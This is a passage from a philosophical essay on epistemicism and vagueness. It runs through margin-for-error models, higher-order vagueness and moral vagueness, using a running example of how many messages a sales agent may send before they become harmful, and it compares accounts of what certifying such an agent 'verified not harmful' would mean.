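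Several philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker, defend the KK principle. One way to defend it is to deny that the company may use the second premise repeatedly. In *The uncoordinated teachers puzzle*, Cohen (2023) imagines a teacher, Aya, who emails her students that there will be no quiz on Monday. Her colleague Bob then writes that if they know from Aya's message that there is no quiz on a certain day, there will be none on the next day either. The students can rule out Monday and Tuesday but not Wednesday, because their knowledge about Tuesday comes partly from Bob, and his rule covers only what they learned from Aya. Cohen thinks that Magoo is in the same position. A margin for eyesight applies to what he knows by sight, so he can use it only once, because what he then infers is no longer purely visual knowledge.

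This is a good reply for eyesight but less convincing for vague words. If the company infers that a certain number of messages is harmless, its conclusion still contains the word "harmless", and a slightly different meaning could make that conclusion false. The same margin therefore seems to apply however the company arrived at its belief.

In *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, Halpern (2018) separates the state of the world from the state of the observer. In his example, a robot tastes coffee with a sensor that measures sugar in steps of ten grains and can be off by almost four grains. Two cups with slightly different amounts of sugar may produce the same reading, and one cup may produce different readings at different times. But any two readings are either the same or different. If the robot's knowledge depends only on its reading, which it can always access, then it knows what it knows.

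Dutant adopts part of this idea. What Magoo can know depends on his estimate of the tree's height, so if he estimates 100 inches, he cannot know that the tree is not 99. Whether he knows that he knows something depends on how well he can tell what his own estimate is, which may vary from person to person. Epistemicists have difficulty saying what corresponds to the sensor reading. Halpern does not need to, because he gives up the objective boundary and lets what counts as a heap depend partly on the observer. An epistemicist could appeal to a person's impression of where harm begins, but two people with the same impression would still be using a word whose meaning depends on how everyone else uses it.

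### Whether anyone knows the clearest cases

In the table, zero messages are still "definitely" harmless with six repetitions of the word, but not with seven. After seven steps, the lowest cutoff within reach is 31 − 35 = −4, and a word with that cutoff would count even a day without messages as harmful. A higher cutoff would only postpone this failure, to the 201st "definitely" if *c* were 1,001. With *c* at 31, a hundred messages, the clear case of harm, are no longer "definitely" harmful at the fourteenth repetition.

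Mario Gómez-Torrente and Delia Graff Fara raised this kind of objection against Williamson. If we know anything, know that we know it, and so on without end, then surely we know the clearest cases in this way, such as that a man with no hair is bald or that a day without messages is harmless. A fixed margin leaves us with no such knowledge, however obvious the case. Williamson (2002), in *Epistemicist models*, replied that their work had added to our understanding of the fine structure of vagueness but had not undermined the epistemicist account of it.

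The reply is reasonable about the cutoff itself. Zero messages fail to be harmless with seven "definitely"s, but this does not make them a borderline case, and people can still know that they are harmless. Few of us could explain the difference between sixth-order and seventh-order knowledge, so our intuitions are not strong evidence that the seventh order exists. Dutant still finds the general result surprising. If it is right, no possible creature with inexact knowledge of a tree's height could know at every order that the tree is taller than a thousandth of an inch, however well it reasons.

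One way to protect the clearest cases is to leave out some of the points. A day without follow-up messages cannot harm a customer through the number of messages, so perhaps no word with a cutoff of zero or less could mean "harmful". If the lowest possible cutoff is 1, zero messages are harmless at every point, so they remain harmless however many "definitely"s are added. But this protects only zero. A single message is harmful at point 1, which is six steps of five messages from 31, so one message a day is still "harmless" with five "definitely"s in front of the word, but not with six.

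It is also unclear why we may leave those points out. Dorr observes in *How vagueness could cut out at any order* that a series of tiny changes in usage could lead from our language to one in which even "not" and "or" mean something else. If all the meanings along the way count, not even a truth of logic stays true with an endless series of "definitely"s in front of it. Anyone who wants to keep zero messages has to explain why some meanings are too remote to matter at all.

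Goldstein (2024), in *Iterated Knowledge*, argues that it matters if knowledge runs out at high orders, because we need knowledge at every order to act. Suppose someone may drive only if sober. If she has drunk two beers and does not know whether she is sober, she should not drive, even if she is in fact sober. Goldstein generalises from such cases that if you may do something only when a condition holds, you may do it only when you know that it holds. Knowing is then itself a condition, so you must also know that you know, and so on without end. If the sales agent may send a message only when it is harmless, and nobody knows at every order that one message is harmless, then the agent may never send any. Goldstein thinks that we obviously may do many such things, and so rejects the fixed margin.

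One of the replacements in *Iterated Knowledge* is a variable margin, which is always greater than zero but can be smaller in some places than in others. Suppose the cutoff falls between whole numbers, and the margin at any cutoff above 21 is half the distance down to 21. From 31, the first step reaches down to 26, the second to 23.5 and the third to 22.25. No number of steps reaches 21, so 21 messages are harmless with any number of "definitely"s. The drawback is that if the cutoff were 21.2, the margin would be only 0.1, and people could know the cutoff almost exactly. It is hard to see what in our use of "harmful" could make knowledge so much easier there.

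*Knowing to infinity* (Fiat 2025) shows that the margin-for-error principle, without being weakened, is consistent with knowing some things at every order and others only up to some order. For example, in the model whose lowest cutoff is 1, we know at every order that zero messages are harmless, but we know only up to the fifth order that one message is harmless.

Salow, in *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge*, doubts that the number of orders measures how good our knowledge is. Suppose someone correctly counts 350 people in a lecture room but could easily have miscounted by up to five. She knows that there are at most 355 people. She does not know that she knows this, because if there were 355 she would know only that there were at most 360. An oracle then tells her that she did not miscount by any number from one to five. Combining this with her count, she now knows that there are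 exactly 350 people, and she can know it at as many orders as she knows the oracle to be reliable. She can therefore also know at all those orders that there are at most 355. But the oracle would have said the same if there had been 360 people, so it gave her no new reason to believe that there are at most 355.

If Salow is right, passing more rounds of "definitely" does not by itself make zero messages better known to be harmless than 25. That weakens the objection from the clearest cases. It also makes it harder to explain why the higher orders matter. Salow thinks such examples lend some support to the KK principle.

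### Whether "definitely" is itself vague

In the fixed-margin model, "definitely harmless" has borderline cases too. The last definitely harmless count is 25 at point 31, 20 at point 26 and 30 at point 36, so the counts from 21 to 30 are borderline. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. A sentence is first-order vague if it has borderline cases, second-order vague if it is also vague whether the sentence is definitely true or definitely false, and so on.

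In 1999 Williamson presented an argument, without endorsing it, that vagueness which reaches the second order never stops. It assumes that similarity between points works both ways: if point 27 is within the margin of 31, then 31 is within the margin of 27. Now suppose that *p* is true at 31. Every point within the margin of 31 also has 31 within its own margin, so at none of them is *p* definitely false. This gives the principle

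**(B)** If *p*, then definitely not definitely not *p*.

Williamson uses (B) to derive that "definitely *p*" is equivalent to "definitely not definitely not definitely *p*". The longer sentence has two more "definitely"s, so it belongs two orders higher. If vagueness had stopped by that order, the longer sentence would be precise, and so would the shorter one, since they are equivalent. So vagueness cannot stop at the third order or later unless it had already stopped by the second.

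Mahtani objects to the assumption that similarity works both ways. A statement is "definitely" true if it is true at all sufficiently similar points. Because "sufficiently similar" is vague, "definitely" could itself have had a slightly different meaning. If the points include the possible meanings of "definitely", the width of the margin can differ from one point to another. Mahtani compares two people who live five miles apart. One counts anyone within ten miles as near and the other only people within one mile, so only the first would say that she lives near the other.

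The message example shows how (B) can fail. Suppose the margin has width 5 at point 31 and width 3 at point 27. Then 27 is within the margin of 31, but 31 is outside the margin of 27, which runs from 24 to 30. "30 messages are harmless" is true at 31, so (B) requires it to be definite at 31 that this sentence is not definitely false. But the sentence is false at every point from 24 to 30, so it is definitely false at 27. Because 27 is within the margin of 31, the requirement is not met at 31.

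Mahtani concludes that epistemicists have no reason to accept Williamson's argument. That conclusion leaves open whether vagueness ever stops, and Dorr constructs a model in which it can stop at any order. The points are the numbers strictly between 1 and 2, and the margin at each point is a third of the number. A sentence that is true below 4/3 and false from there on is borderline everywhere, because every point has within its margin both points where the sentence is true and points where it is false. There is then no further vagueness about whether the sentence is borderline. A sentence that is true only below 16/9 is definitely true at exactly the points below 4/3, so its vagueness lasts one order longer, and Dorr continues the series without end.

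If we add the end points 1 and 2 to the construction, any vagueness beyond the first order continues at every higher order. Dorr doubts that such models are realistic, because they leave out the more remote meanings that many steps would reach, and he thinks that every sentence is vague at arbitrarily high orders. Giving up (B) does not free epistemicists from everything that follows from it. Dorr reports that Andrew Bacon derives some of its other consequences from a weaker principle, which still holds if the possible meanings vary continuously and the width never changes by a factor of two within a single margin.

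Williamson has suggested in conversation with Dorr that for some purposes we may ignore the vagueness of "definitely" and count only those possible meanings of the language on which "definitely" means what it actually does. That would remove this source of variation in the width. Dorr replies that "indiscriminable", the word Williamson uses to explain "definitely", seems to be vague in the same way as any other word, so it is not clear what we would learn by treating it differently.

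### Knowing the width and knowing one's own limits

In the fixed-margin model, the width *m* is 5 at every point, so vagueness does not prevent anyone from knowing it exactly. But knowing it would not help the company locate the cutoff more precisely. If the company knows that it knows that 20 messages are harmless, it can add the width and infer that 25 are harmless, which it could already know. To infer that 30 are harmless, it would have to know that it knows that 25 are, and it cannot. The epistemicist can therefore accept that the margin is known exactly, because she rejects the KK principle.

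But probably no one could know exactly how far the meaning of "harmful" might easily have shifted. Dutant and Rosenkranz consider product margin models, in which people are also uncertain about the margin's width. Each point consists of a cutoff and a width, and the width has its own margin. The two margins are independent, so any cutoff within the first can be combined with any width within the second.

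Suppose the actual cutoff is 31 with a width of 5, and the width could easily have been one more or one less. People can still know that up to 25 messages are harmless. But for all they know, the cutoff might be 26 with a width of 6, and then only counts up to 19 would be definitely harmless. The second "definitely" thus takes away six messages instead of five, the third takes away seven, and the fourth eight, which leaves 4 as the highest harmless count. Knowledge runs out sooner when the width is uncertain, because the fifth "definitely" excludes even a count of zero, which a fixed width of 5 would exclude only at the seventh.

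Dutant and Rosenkranz find a more serious fault in both kinds of model. If you look at a distant clock whose hand seems to be around 20, you can surely know of several particular positions, such as 19 and 20, that you are unable to rule them out. They call this pointed knowledge of inexactness. In a fixed-margin model it is impossible. Let the hand be at 20 and the margin be 5. For all you know, the hand is at 15, and if it were, you would be able to rule out every position after 20. For all you know, it is at 25, and if it were, you would be able to rule out every position before 20. So the only position of which you know that you cannot rule it out is 20 itself. (You cannot use this to discover that the hand is at 20, because you do not know that you know it.)

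A product margin makes the problem worse, because it adds possibilities without removing any. For all you know, the hand is at 25 and your margin is only 4, in which case you could rule out 20 too. So there is no position that you know you cannot rule out.

An equally odd result is that no number of messages in the example is definitely a borderline case. At point 36, every count up to 30 is definitely harmless. At point 26, every count from 31 upwards is definitely harmful. Both points are within the margin around 31, so no count is borderline at every point within the margin. The same is true for any fixed width. If a fixed-margin model were right, nobody could know of any particular number that it is a borderline case of "harmful", just as nobody could know that a man of 180 centimetres is a borderline case of "tall". Yet we seem to recognise such cases easily, and discussions of vagueness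 usually begin with them.

The repair that Dutant and Rosenkranz propose is to let the margin widen. If the hand looks to you as if it is around 20 and is in fact at 30, your view of it must be rather poor, so you must know less about where it is. What you know therefore links the position of the hand to how exact your knowledge is. In their first model, you know that your knowledge is at its best if the hand is at some position *o*, where it has a width *w*. If the hand is at *x*, the positions that you cannot rule out run

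from *o* − *w* − |*o* − *x*| to *o* + *w* + |*o* − *x*|.

With *o* = 20 and *w* = 5, the range is 15 to 25 if the hand is at 20, 13 to 27 if it is at 22, and 10 to 30 if it is at 25. Wherever the hand is, the range includes every position from 15 to 25, so you can know that you cannot rule out any of those positions.

In their second model, the range grows only on the side where the hand is. With the same *o* and *w* and the hand at 23, the range runs from 15 to 28. This model suits someone estimating the price of a full shopping cart. A few expensive items hidden at the bottom would make her worse at judging the highest possible total, but no worse at judging the lowest.

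Applied to the cutoff, with *o* = 31 and *w* = 5, the first model gives a range of 26 to 36 at point 31 and of 21 to 41 at point 26. Every range includes the cutoffs from 26 to 36, so the ten counts from 26 to 35 are now definitely borderline, however many "definitely"s we add. The other results are the same as with a fixed margin. The lowest cutoff within reach is 26 after one step, 21 after two and 16 after three, and a count of zero messages still stops qualifying as harmless at the seventh "definitely". So widening the margin lets people know their own limits, but it doesn't let them know at every order what is harmless.

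People can no longer know the exact width of the range. They know the rule that connects it to the cutoff, but they do not know the cutoff. In the example, half the width is 5 if the cutoff is 31 and 10 if the cutoff is 26 or 36. People at point 31 can know that half the width is at least 5 and at most 10.

Dutant and Rosenkranz also relax the still demanding assumption that people know the rule exactly. Suppose that people know the ends of each range only to within *k* positions. If the narrowest range is more than 2*k* wide, there are still some positions that they know they cannot rule out. But now they can know this, too, without knowing that they know it. Suppose the hand is at 30, the narrowest range is 25 to 35, and *k* = 1. You know that you cannot rule out 26, because the narrowest range could be at most one position tighter at each end, and 26 to 34 still includes 26. But you do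 not know that you know this, because the range might be 26 to 34, and if it were, then for all you knew it might be 27 to 33, which leaves out 26. Dutant and Rosenkranz then let the margin *k* itself widen, and so on at every higher order.

The widening models suit clocks and shopping carts better than they suit the meaning of a word. A clock hand looks as if it is near some position *o*, which explains why *o* is special and why you know the hand's position less precisely the further it is from *o*. Dutant and Rosenkranz leave open whether appearances, reliability or something else explains this link. For "harmful", the range is supposed to consist of the meanings that the word could easily have had. An epistemicist who wants a widening margin would have to explain why one possible cutoff is the centre, and why the word's meaning could more easily have been very different if its cutoff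 had been further from that centre. Williamson's claim that meaning depends on usage in a complicated way does not yet explain this.

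## Whether shifting usage explains the ignorance, and whether it does so for a moral word

On the margin-for-error models, "harmful" could easily have had a slightly different cutoff, and this possibility stops people from knowing the cutoff it has. Some critics deny that a possible change of meaning can prevent knowledge. Others accept that it can but deny that moral words change meaning so easily.

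### Why the nearby error has to be a difference in meaning

The ordinary margin-for-error requirement covers mistakes about how things are. Suppose again that the cutoff is 31, and that a customer who received 30 messages judges that today's messages were harmless. The agent could easily have sent one more, and she would have made the same judgment and been wrong, so she does not know that today's messages were harmless.

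That requirement does not stop her from knowing that 30 messages a day are harmless because, as Dorr argued about heaps, if this is true, it is true in every possible situation. An extra message could not make it false, since it is about 30 messages, not however many she happened to get. The same goes for the judgement that 31 is the smallest harmful number.

Williamson calls an extra message a worldly difference between cases, and a change in what the sentence says a semantic one. He holds that vagueness blocks knowledge through close cases that differ from ours only semantically. The requirement he needs is called metalinguistic safety:

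*Someone who accepts a sentence knows what it says only if, in every close case where she would still accept it and the things under discussion are the same, the sentence is true with the meaning it has in that case.*

The sentence "30 messages a day are harmless" fails this test if "harmful" could easily have had a cutoff of 30. Williamson also considers differences in meaning for a reason unrelated to vagueness. Mathematical truths are all necessary, so the ordinary requirement would count any lucky mathematical guess as safe. He adds that the differences in meaning that matter in mathematics are usually much larger than those involved in vagueness, and that speakers would notice them.

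Because the test applies to sentences, definiteness depends on wording, as it did with "furze" and "gorse". If it depended only on meaning, and a sentence's meaning were just the set of possible situations in which it is true, no count would be borderline. "30 messages are harmless", if true, would mean the same as "0 = 0", which is definitely true, so it would be definitely true as well. If it were false, its negation would be definitely true for the same reason. John Hawthorne's *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (2022) gives an example of how wording matters. Let "Roger" name the number 1 if Hawthorne is happy and 0 if he is not. If he is a borderline case of being happy, nobody can tell whether Roger is 1. But if he is happy, "Roger is 1" arguably states only that 1 is 1, which everybody knows. Similarly, if "harmful" stands for the property of being at least 31 messages, then "31 messages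 are harmful" may state only that 31 is at least 31, which the company already knows, though not in the words of its policy.

### Sentences about the word itself

Yli-Vakkuri (2016) explains in *Epistemicism and modality* that in the close cases, the sentence must be false and the things under discussion must be as they actually are. The paper discusses two definitions of a definite sentence, both from the philosopher Michael Caie. On the first, a sentence is definite if what it says in each close case is true in that case. On the second, it is definite if what it says in each close case is true in the actual case. Caie thinks both definitions have crippling defects.

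Each has a problem in the message example. "The agent sent twelve messages today" contains nothing vague, but in some close case the agent sent thirteen. If we judge the sentence by the facts of that case, it is false there and so not definite. Using the facts of the actual case solves this, but those include facts about language. Everyone who understands "harmful" knows that the word applies to 31 messages if and only if 31 messages are harmful. In a close case where the cutoff is 32, the second half of that sentence means that 31 is at least 32, which is false. The first half is still true, because it is about the word, which actually applies to 31 messages. So the sentence is not definite, even though everyone knows it is true.

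Williamson concedes that his distinction is hard to apply to sentences that both use a word and talk about it. He would rather refine the explanation than drop it, just as a scientist may start by treating two features as independent while knowing that they are not entirely so. Yli-Vakkuri refines it with a formal model that adds a dimension for "definitely" to the two that logicians use for "necessarily" and "actually". He describes the model as only a start on answering the critics.

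A further problem comes from the sentence "The word 'harmful' refers to the property of being at least 31 messages a day". Nobody knows that this is true. Yet the sentence only mentions "harmful" and does not use it, so a change in the meaning of "harmful" would not change what the sentence says. Williamson's answer is that "refers" could also easily have meant something slightly different. Magidor, in *Epistemicism, Distribution, and the Argument from Vagueness*, rejects this answer. She holds that such sentences are definite, and so accepts all of the following:

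1. Definitely, "harmful" refers to the property of being at least 31 messages a day.
2. Definitely, if "harmful" refers to that property, then 31 messages a day are harmful.
3. It is not definite that 31 messages a day are harmful.

This combination is impossible in the margin models. In those models a definite sentence is true at every point within the margin, and if 1 and 2 are both true at every such point, so is the claim that 31 messages are harmful. If Magidor is right, the models are wrong about the logic of "definitely". Our ignorance of what "harmful" refers to would also be of an ordinary kind. The word could easily have referred to something else, and we would have believed the same about it.

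### Whether knowledge requires metalinguistic safety

Kearns and Magidor (2008), in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, assume for most of their argument that vague words have exact cutoffs. They object only to Williamson's explanation of why we cannot know them. Their main objection is that knowledge does not require metalinguistic safety, which they support with a series of cases in which someone's belief lacks it but is still knowledge. They also argue that even if knowledge did require it, it would not follow that the cutoffs are unknowable.

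The requirement might be too weak because it concerns only close cases where the person would still accept the sentence. Suppose someone's opinion about the cutoff followed usage exactly, so that she says 31 as things are but would have said 30 if people had used "harmful" a little more strictly. She would meet the requirement, so Williamson has to add that no human opinion follows usage so closely. That is plausible, but it is a claim about human abilities. Hawthorne points out that Williamson's view allows creatures with far greater powers to know the cutoff, and presumably allows us to learn it from them.

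A counterexample to the requirement itself needs a well-founded belief expressed in words that could easily have meant something else. Suppose a chemist learned at school that water is H₂O, and later almost took a job on a planet where "water" is the name of a different liquid that fills the rivers. If she had taken the job, her word would have come to stand for that liquid after decades there. She would still have accepted "Water is H₂O", but it would have been false. She turned the job down, and it is hard to believe that she doesn't know that water is H₂O just because she nearly moved.

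Williamson could reply that vagueness involves only slight differences in meaning, and this one is large. But he counts large differences in mathematics, so he would have to explain why they matter for a theorem and not for water. A better reply is that the chemist has evidence about the liquid, while someone who knows what 30 messages do to the customer, and judges them harmless, has little basis for that judgement except her feeling for the word. She would have had the same feeling if the cutoff had been 30. This reply preserves the explanation for "harmful", but the explanation now depends partly on the basis of the judgement, when metalinguistic safety was supposed to be enough on its own.

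Epistemicists could also look for another explanation. Kearns and Magidor are somewhat sympathetic to the idea that the reference of a vague word is arbitrary, as if a lottery had picked one cutoff from the candidates. They admit that this does not explain what is special about vagueness. A mathematician who says "let *n* be some natural number" also refers arbitrarily, but not vaguely. Sorensen once suggested that no explanation is necessary. But without one, epistemicists cannot say how borderline cases differ from other things we do not know, such as the number of stars.

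### Ignorance across the whole borderline area

People cannot judge some cases well away from the cutoff, and an explanation of why they cannot find the cutoff may not explain this.

Suppose that the cutoff is 31 messages and competent speakers cannot tell whether any given number from 15 to 50 is harmful. Metalinguistic safety explains why nobody knows that 15 messages are harmless only if the cutoff could easily have been 15, and why nobody knows that 50 are harmful only if it could easily have been 51. This requires that slight changes in usage could halve the cutoff or raise it by two thirds. If they move it by only one or two messages, people should be able to know that 15 messages are harmless.

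An epistemicist might appeal to Williamson's suggestion that meaning depends chaotically on usage, so that small changes in usage can have large effects on meaning. But if a slight change in usage could have moved the cutoff from 31 to 15, we need to know why it could not have moved the cutoff to 2, which everyone is sure is harmless.

The gap between knowing and knowing that one knows offers a more promising answer. Cautious people may call a number harmless or harmful only when they know that they know it is. With a margin of five, they would say nothing about the numbers from 21 to 40. If they insisted on one more level of knowledge, they would say nothing about those from 16 to 45. A narrow margin can therefore make people hesitate over a wide range of numbers. But this explanation also implies that many of these cases are not borderline, because people could know the answer if they were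 less cautious. Nor does it help with people who are not cautious. If two of them confidently disagree about 20 messages, one of them may know the answer, whereas on Wright's view neither need be mistaken.

### Moral Twin Earth

"Harmful" may also differ from the standard examples of vague words because it is partly a moral word. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons's Moral Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that the meanings of moral words depend less on how people use them. Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, adapts it to vagueness. A twin community speaks a language like English and blames people for doing what it calls "wrong", but applies the word slightly more leniently than we do. For example, its members more readily accept cutting off a bystander's arm to save several lives. Intuitively, they mean the same by "wrong" as we do, and they disagree with us about what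 is wrong. If they applied "bald" slightly differently than we do, we would say they meant something slightly different by it.

If "wrong" is stable in this way, there are no close cases where our moral sentences mean something else. A sentence stating a basic moral truth therefore could not easily have been false through a difference in meaning, and because that truth is necessary, the sentence could not have been false through a difference in the world either. Williamson's explanation relies on shifts in meaning, so it cannot account for our ignorance of such truths.

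The intuition about the twins is not conclusive. We might feel that we disagree with them because they want to allow something we want to prevent, and people can clash in that way even if their words have different meanings. Miriam Schoenfield argues for stability without relying on this intuition.

### Schoenfield's argument that moral vagueness is in the world

In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016), Schoenfield imagines Cheryl and her partner agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist arrives with survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". The couple, who are experts on language, study the data all night and conclude that the word applies to this abortion, so the abortion is permissible. Schoenfield finds it absurd that they could settle the question this way. It would not be absurd to settle whether a man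 is bald by studying how people use "bald".

She is arguing about moral realism, which for her means that moral truths are necessary and that moral properties belong to the basic structure of the world, whatever anyone thinks of them. Her conclusion is that if realism is true and moral words are vague, the vagueness is ontic: it would remain even for speakers who knew everything and had a perfect language for describing the world. She argues by elimination:

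1. Suppose that small changes in usage change what "permissible" refers to. Then information about usage could settle moral questions, as in Cheryl's case, and it cannot.
2. Suppose that they do not. Then something other than small details of usage must fix the reference. The word might be drawn to an especially natural property, or it might stand for whatever best fits its role in practical reasoning.
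3. If there is exactly one such property and it has an exact boundary, the word is not vague.
4. If it is unsettled which property it is, better language would not settle it, so the vagueness is in the world.

Schoenfield argues that epistemicism does not solve the problem for realists. Williamson's explanation needs small changes in usage to change what a word refers to, and on her view they don't do so for moral words. Sorensen's truth-maker gaps can affect only contingent truths, she argues, and moral truths are necessary. If a lottery fixed the reference of "permissible", either nobody could ever learn the result, or Cheryl could settle her question by learning it, even though she would have no reason to care how a lottery came out.

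### Replies to Schoenfield

Hawthorne replies that the anthropologist's data would not settle Cheryl's question, because on Williamson's theory no human can calculate meaning from usage. The conditional "If people use the word in such-and-such a way, then this abortion is permissible" could be a necessary truth and still be borderline. A being that knew how meaning depends on every detail of usage and surroundings could work out the answer. If it told Cheryl that "permissible" applies to this abortion and she trusted it, she would be right to conclude that the abortion is permissible.

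This is a good answer to the story as Schoenfield tells it. It is less satisfying for a realist, because the being's answer would still depend partly on how strangers talk. Hawthorne can say that their talk determines only which question Cheryl is asking, not the answer to it. But it is odd that she could have agonised just as much, in the same words, over a slightly different question.

Hawthorne also considers what happens if "permissible" does refer stably to one special property. On Williamson's theory, our ignorance of that property's boundary would then have a source other than vagueness, like our ignorance of whether a certain creature is conscious or of a rod's length to the nearest nanometre. Schoenfield agrees that a realist can say this but regards it as denying that moral vagueness exists, so the two disagree less than they seem to. A company that wants to know where harm begins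 has little reason to care whether philosophers call its ignorance vagueness, as long as it knows whether anyone could remove that ignorance.

Tom Dougherty and Cristian Constantinescu object to hidden moral boundaries in general, arguing that moral facts must be able to guide action and so cannot be unknowable. Hawthorne answers that unknowable moral facts follow from ordinary logic and a few obvious truths. The reasoning that gives a smallest harmful number also gives a largest number of messages that a company may send, and nobody knows what it is. This limit can still guide action, because people can fear that they are past it, estimate how likely that is, and take precautions. *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning* (Dunaway 2017) proposes that in such cases we should maximise expected moral value, but finds that what this recommends depends on which theory of vagueness is true.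 An epistemicist can weigh each possible cutoff by its probability, but someone who thinks there is no fact about the cutoff has to explain what such a probability would measure.

Sud defends realism against Schoenfield without relying on epistemicism. On his account, "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to blame people for doing what we call wrong. Which acts we apply the word to doesn't affect its reference, so our lenient twins refer to the same thing as we do. But several precise properties may support blame equally well. Cutting off someone's arm to save five lives might have one of these properties and lack another. "Wrong" is then both stable and vague, and the vagueness is in the language.

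Sud disputes Schoenfield's fourth step, arguing that even a language that describes only the world's basic properties can be vague for linguistic reasons. For example, we could stipulate that "elecuark" and "quarton" name the properties of being an electron and being a quark, without settling which word names which. The resulting unclarity comes from our naming, not from the particles. Sud acknowledges that his solution may be unattractive, since it requires a realist to accept a great many precise moral properties.

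### Where "harmful" belongs

"Harmful" combines facts about how someone's life goes with an evaluation of them. Thirty messages a day may disrupt a customer's sleep or make her miss a call from her doctor. Someone who calls the messages harmful is also saying that such effects are bad enough to matter.

In 1924 James Hutton Kidd bred an apple he named "Kidd's Orange Red" because he could not decide on its colour. Schoenfield remarks that nobody who has examined the apple will lie awake wondering whether it is red. Suppose the company knew everything that 30 messages a day do to a customer. If the only remaining question were whether to use the word "harmful", it would be like the question about the apple, and a survey of usage would be a sensible way to answer it. But someone might still want to know whether it is acceptable to treat a customer like this, and the survey would not answer that.

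The result of the twin test also depends on what a community does with the word. Suppose a community calls messages harmful from 28 a day, while we start at 31. They may just use the word slightly more strictly. But if they also blame companies and demand compensation from 28 a day, they seem to disagree with us about how to treat people.

Local customs complicate this test. Receiving 30 messages a day may bother nobody where everyone expects constant messages, but may be distressing elsewhere. The harm then differs, even if the word means the same in both places. Schoenfield similarly argues that what counts as rude depends on convention, but that being rude for no good reason can be wrong everywhere.

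"Harmful" is probably sensitive to usage when it measures damage to someone's welfare, and Williamson's explanation works best there. But "harmful" is more like "wrong" when a safety policy uses it to mark what a company must not do to people. Its boundary may then stay fixed as usage shifts, and epistemicists would need another explanation of why nobody knows where it is.

The boundary may be knowable, and people might miss it only because their moral judgement is too coarse, as the eye is too coarse to measure nanometres. Someone who judges by impression that 30 messages are harmless would have judged the same about 31, so her method is unreliable near the boundary even though the word's meaning is stable. A better method might find the boundary. Nobody has one for harm, but the theory of meaning would no longer rule one out. The philosophers Kerr and Scharp, who deny that the meanings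 of vague words are fragile at all, would not limit this possibility to moral words.

The boundary could also be stable and unknowable for a reason unrelated to usage. *Epistemicism and Moral Vagueness* looks for other sources of moral ignorance in moral dilemmas and in series of cases where each is better than the next but the first is not better than the last. Neither has an obvious counterpart in the message example, where only the number of messages varies and fewer is never worse for the customer. Sorensen's gaps and the reference lottery face Schoenfield's objections. So an epistemicist who says that a stable boundary is unknowable in principle currently has no good explanation of why.

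Finally, harm may have no sharp boundary. Schoenfield thinks that if the vagueness is in the world, it is unclear whether moral thresholds exist. If Sud's account also holds for "harmful", there are several precise properties with different smallest numbers, and no fact about which of them the word refers to. In either case, there is no single hidden number for the company to miss. But anyone who denies the sharp boundary must either reject a step in the classical argument for a smallest harmful number or interpret its conclusion as supervaluationists do.

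## Three accounts of what "verified not harmful" means

Suppose the cutoff is still 31, and the sales company announces that its agent is "verified not harmful" in how many messages it sends. Its customers could understand this in three ways. On the truth account, the agent must never send a customer 31 or more messages in a day, whether or not anyone can tell that 31 is the cutoff. On the knowledge account, someone must also know that the agent's messages stay harmless. On the specification account, the company has proved that the agent obeys a written limit, and the claim that obeying this limit prevents harm is separate.

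### The truth account

A customer who receives 31 messages suffers harm even if every expert has approved them. The truth account captures what matters to her, which is where the count falls relative to the boundary. It also explains how a certificate can be wrong. If a company researches carefully and certifies a limit of 31 in good faith, its certificate is still mistaken, because the agent may send a harmful number of messages. We think about other properties this way too, such as when we accept that a bridge can be strong enough before any engineer has inspected it.

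The truth account is a good account of "not harmful" but a poor one of "verified". Suppose two companies have exactly the same evidence, and each tosses a coin to choose between limits of 30 and 31. One gets 30 and the other gets 31. On the truth account, only the company with a limit of 30 has a verified agent, even though both companies did the same thing and no auditor could ever tell which of them had succeeded.

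### The knowledge account

Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that we should assert only what we know. One of his reasons comes from lotteries. Suppose you hold one of a million tickets, and the winner has been drawn but not announced. If I tell you flatly that your ticket did not win, I am almost certainly right, but you can fairly object that I do not know it. Some philosophers think this rule is too strict for ordinary conversation, where a well-supported belief may be enough. The rule is more plausible for a safety certificate, because the people who rely on it usually cannot examine the evidence themselves.

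On the knowledge account, the company needs this inference:

1. The company knows that in every run, *n* ≤ *N*.
2. The company knows that *N* or fewer messages a day are harmless.
3. Therefore the company knows that in every run, the number of messages is harmless.

The inference assumes that people who know some premises, and correctly deduce a conclusion from them, know the conclusion too.

Machine checking establishes line 1. But the checker would accept the same proof about the gate program with 100 in place of *N*, because the induction never uses the size of the limit. A proof that works just as well for a harmful limit is no evidence for line 2. The company could add the linking premise to its proof as an axiom, and the checker would then accept the conclusion that the agent's messages are harmless. But a checker does not test axioms and can only list them, as Lean does on request,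 so that readers can see what the company has assumed.

A perfect proof of line 1 doesn't make up for doubt about line 2 either. The gate lets some runs reach *N* messages, so once we have proved line 1, the conclusion about harm is true if and only if *N* messages a day are harmless. If the company is 60% confident of that, it should be 60% confident that its agent is harmless in every run.

The table shows how the accounts differ for three possible limits, using the margin of five messages from the margin-for-error models.

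| Limit *N* | Does the agent stay below the true line? | Can anyone know that it does? | Can the company prove *n* ≤ *N*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 31 | No | No | Yes |

In those models, people can also know something without knowing that they know it, so a company could satisfy the knowledge account without being able to know that it had.

Assa (2026), in *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, applies a similar standard to institutions such as banks. *Kp* means that the institution knows *p* well enough to certify it, sign it off at board level or report it to a regulator. *Bp* means that it acts on *p* as a working commitment before it has that assurance. The sales company might stop at 20 messages because it suspects that 21 are harmful, without being able to certify that they are. Assa does not think a high probability is enough for *K*, because an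 institution can reach a true conclusion when slightly different data or a slightly different model would have led it to a false one.

Assa also wants institutions to track cases of the form *p* ∧ ¬*Kp*, where a risk is real and the institution does not know it. No institution can know of such a case in its own affairs. If the company knew that "31 messages are harmful and we do not know that they are", it would know that 31 messages are harmful, and the rest of the sentence would be false. Assa proposes a separate audit layer to record these gaps. This should work for a bank whose model underestimates its losses, because an auditor can discover the losses. But if epistemicism is true, the auditor cannot know that 31 messages are harmful either. She can record only that the company does not know whether its limit permits harm.

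### The specification account

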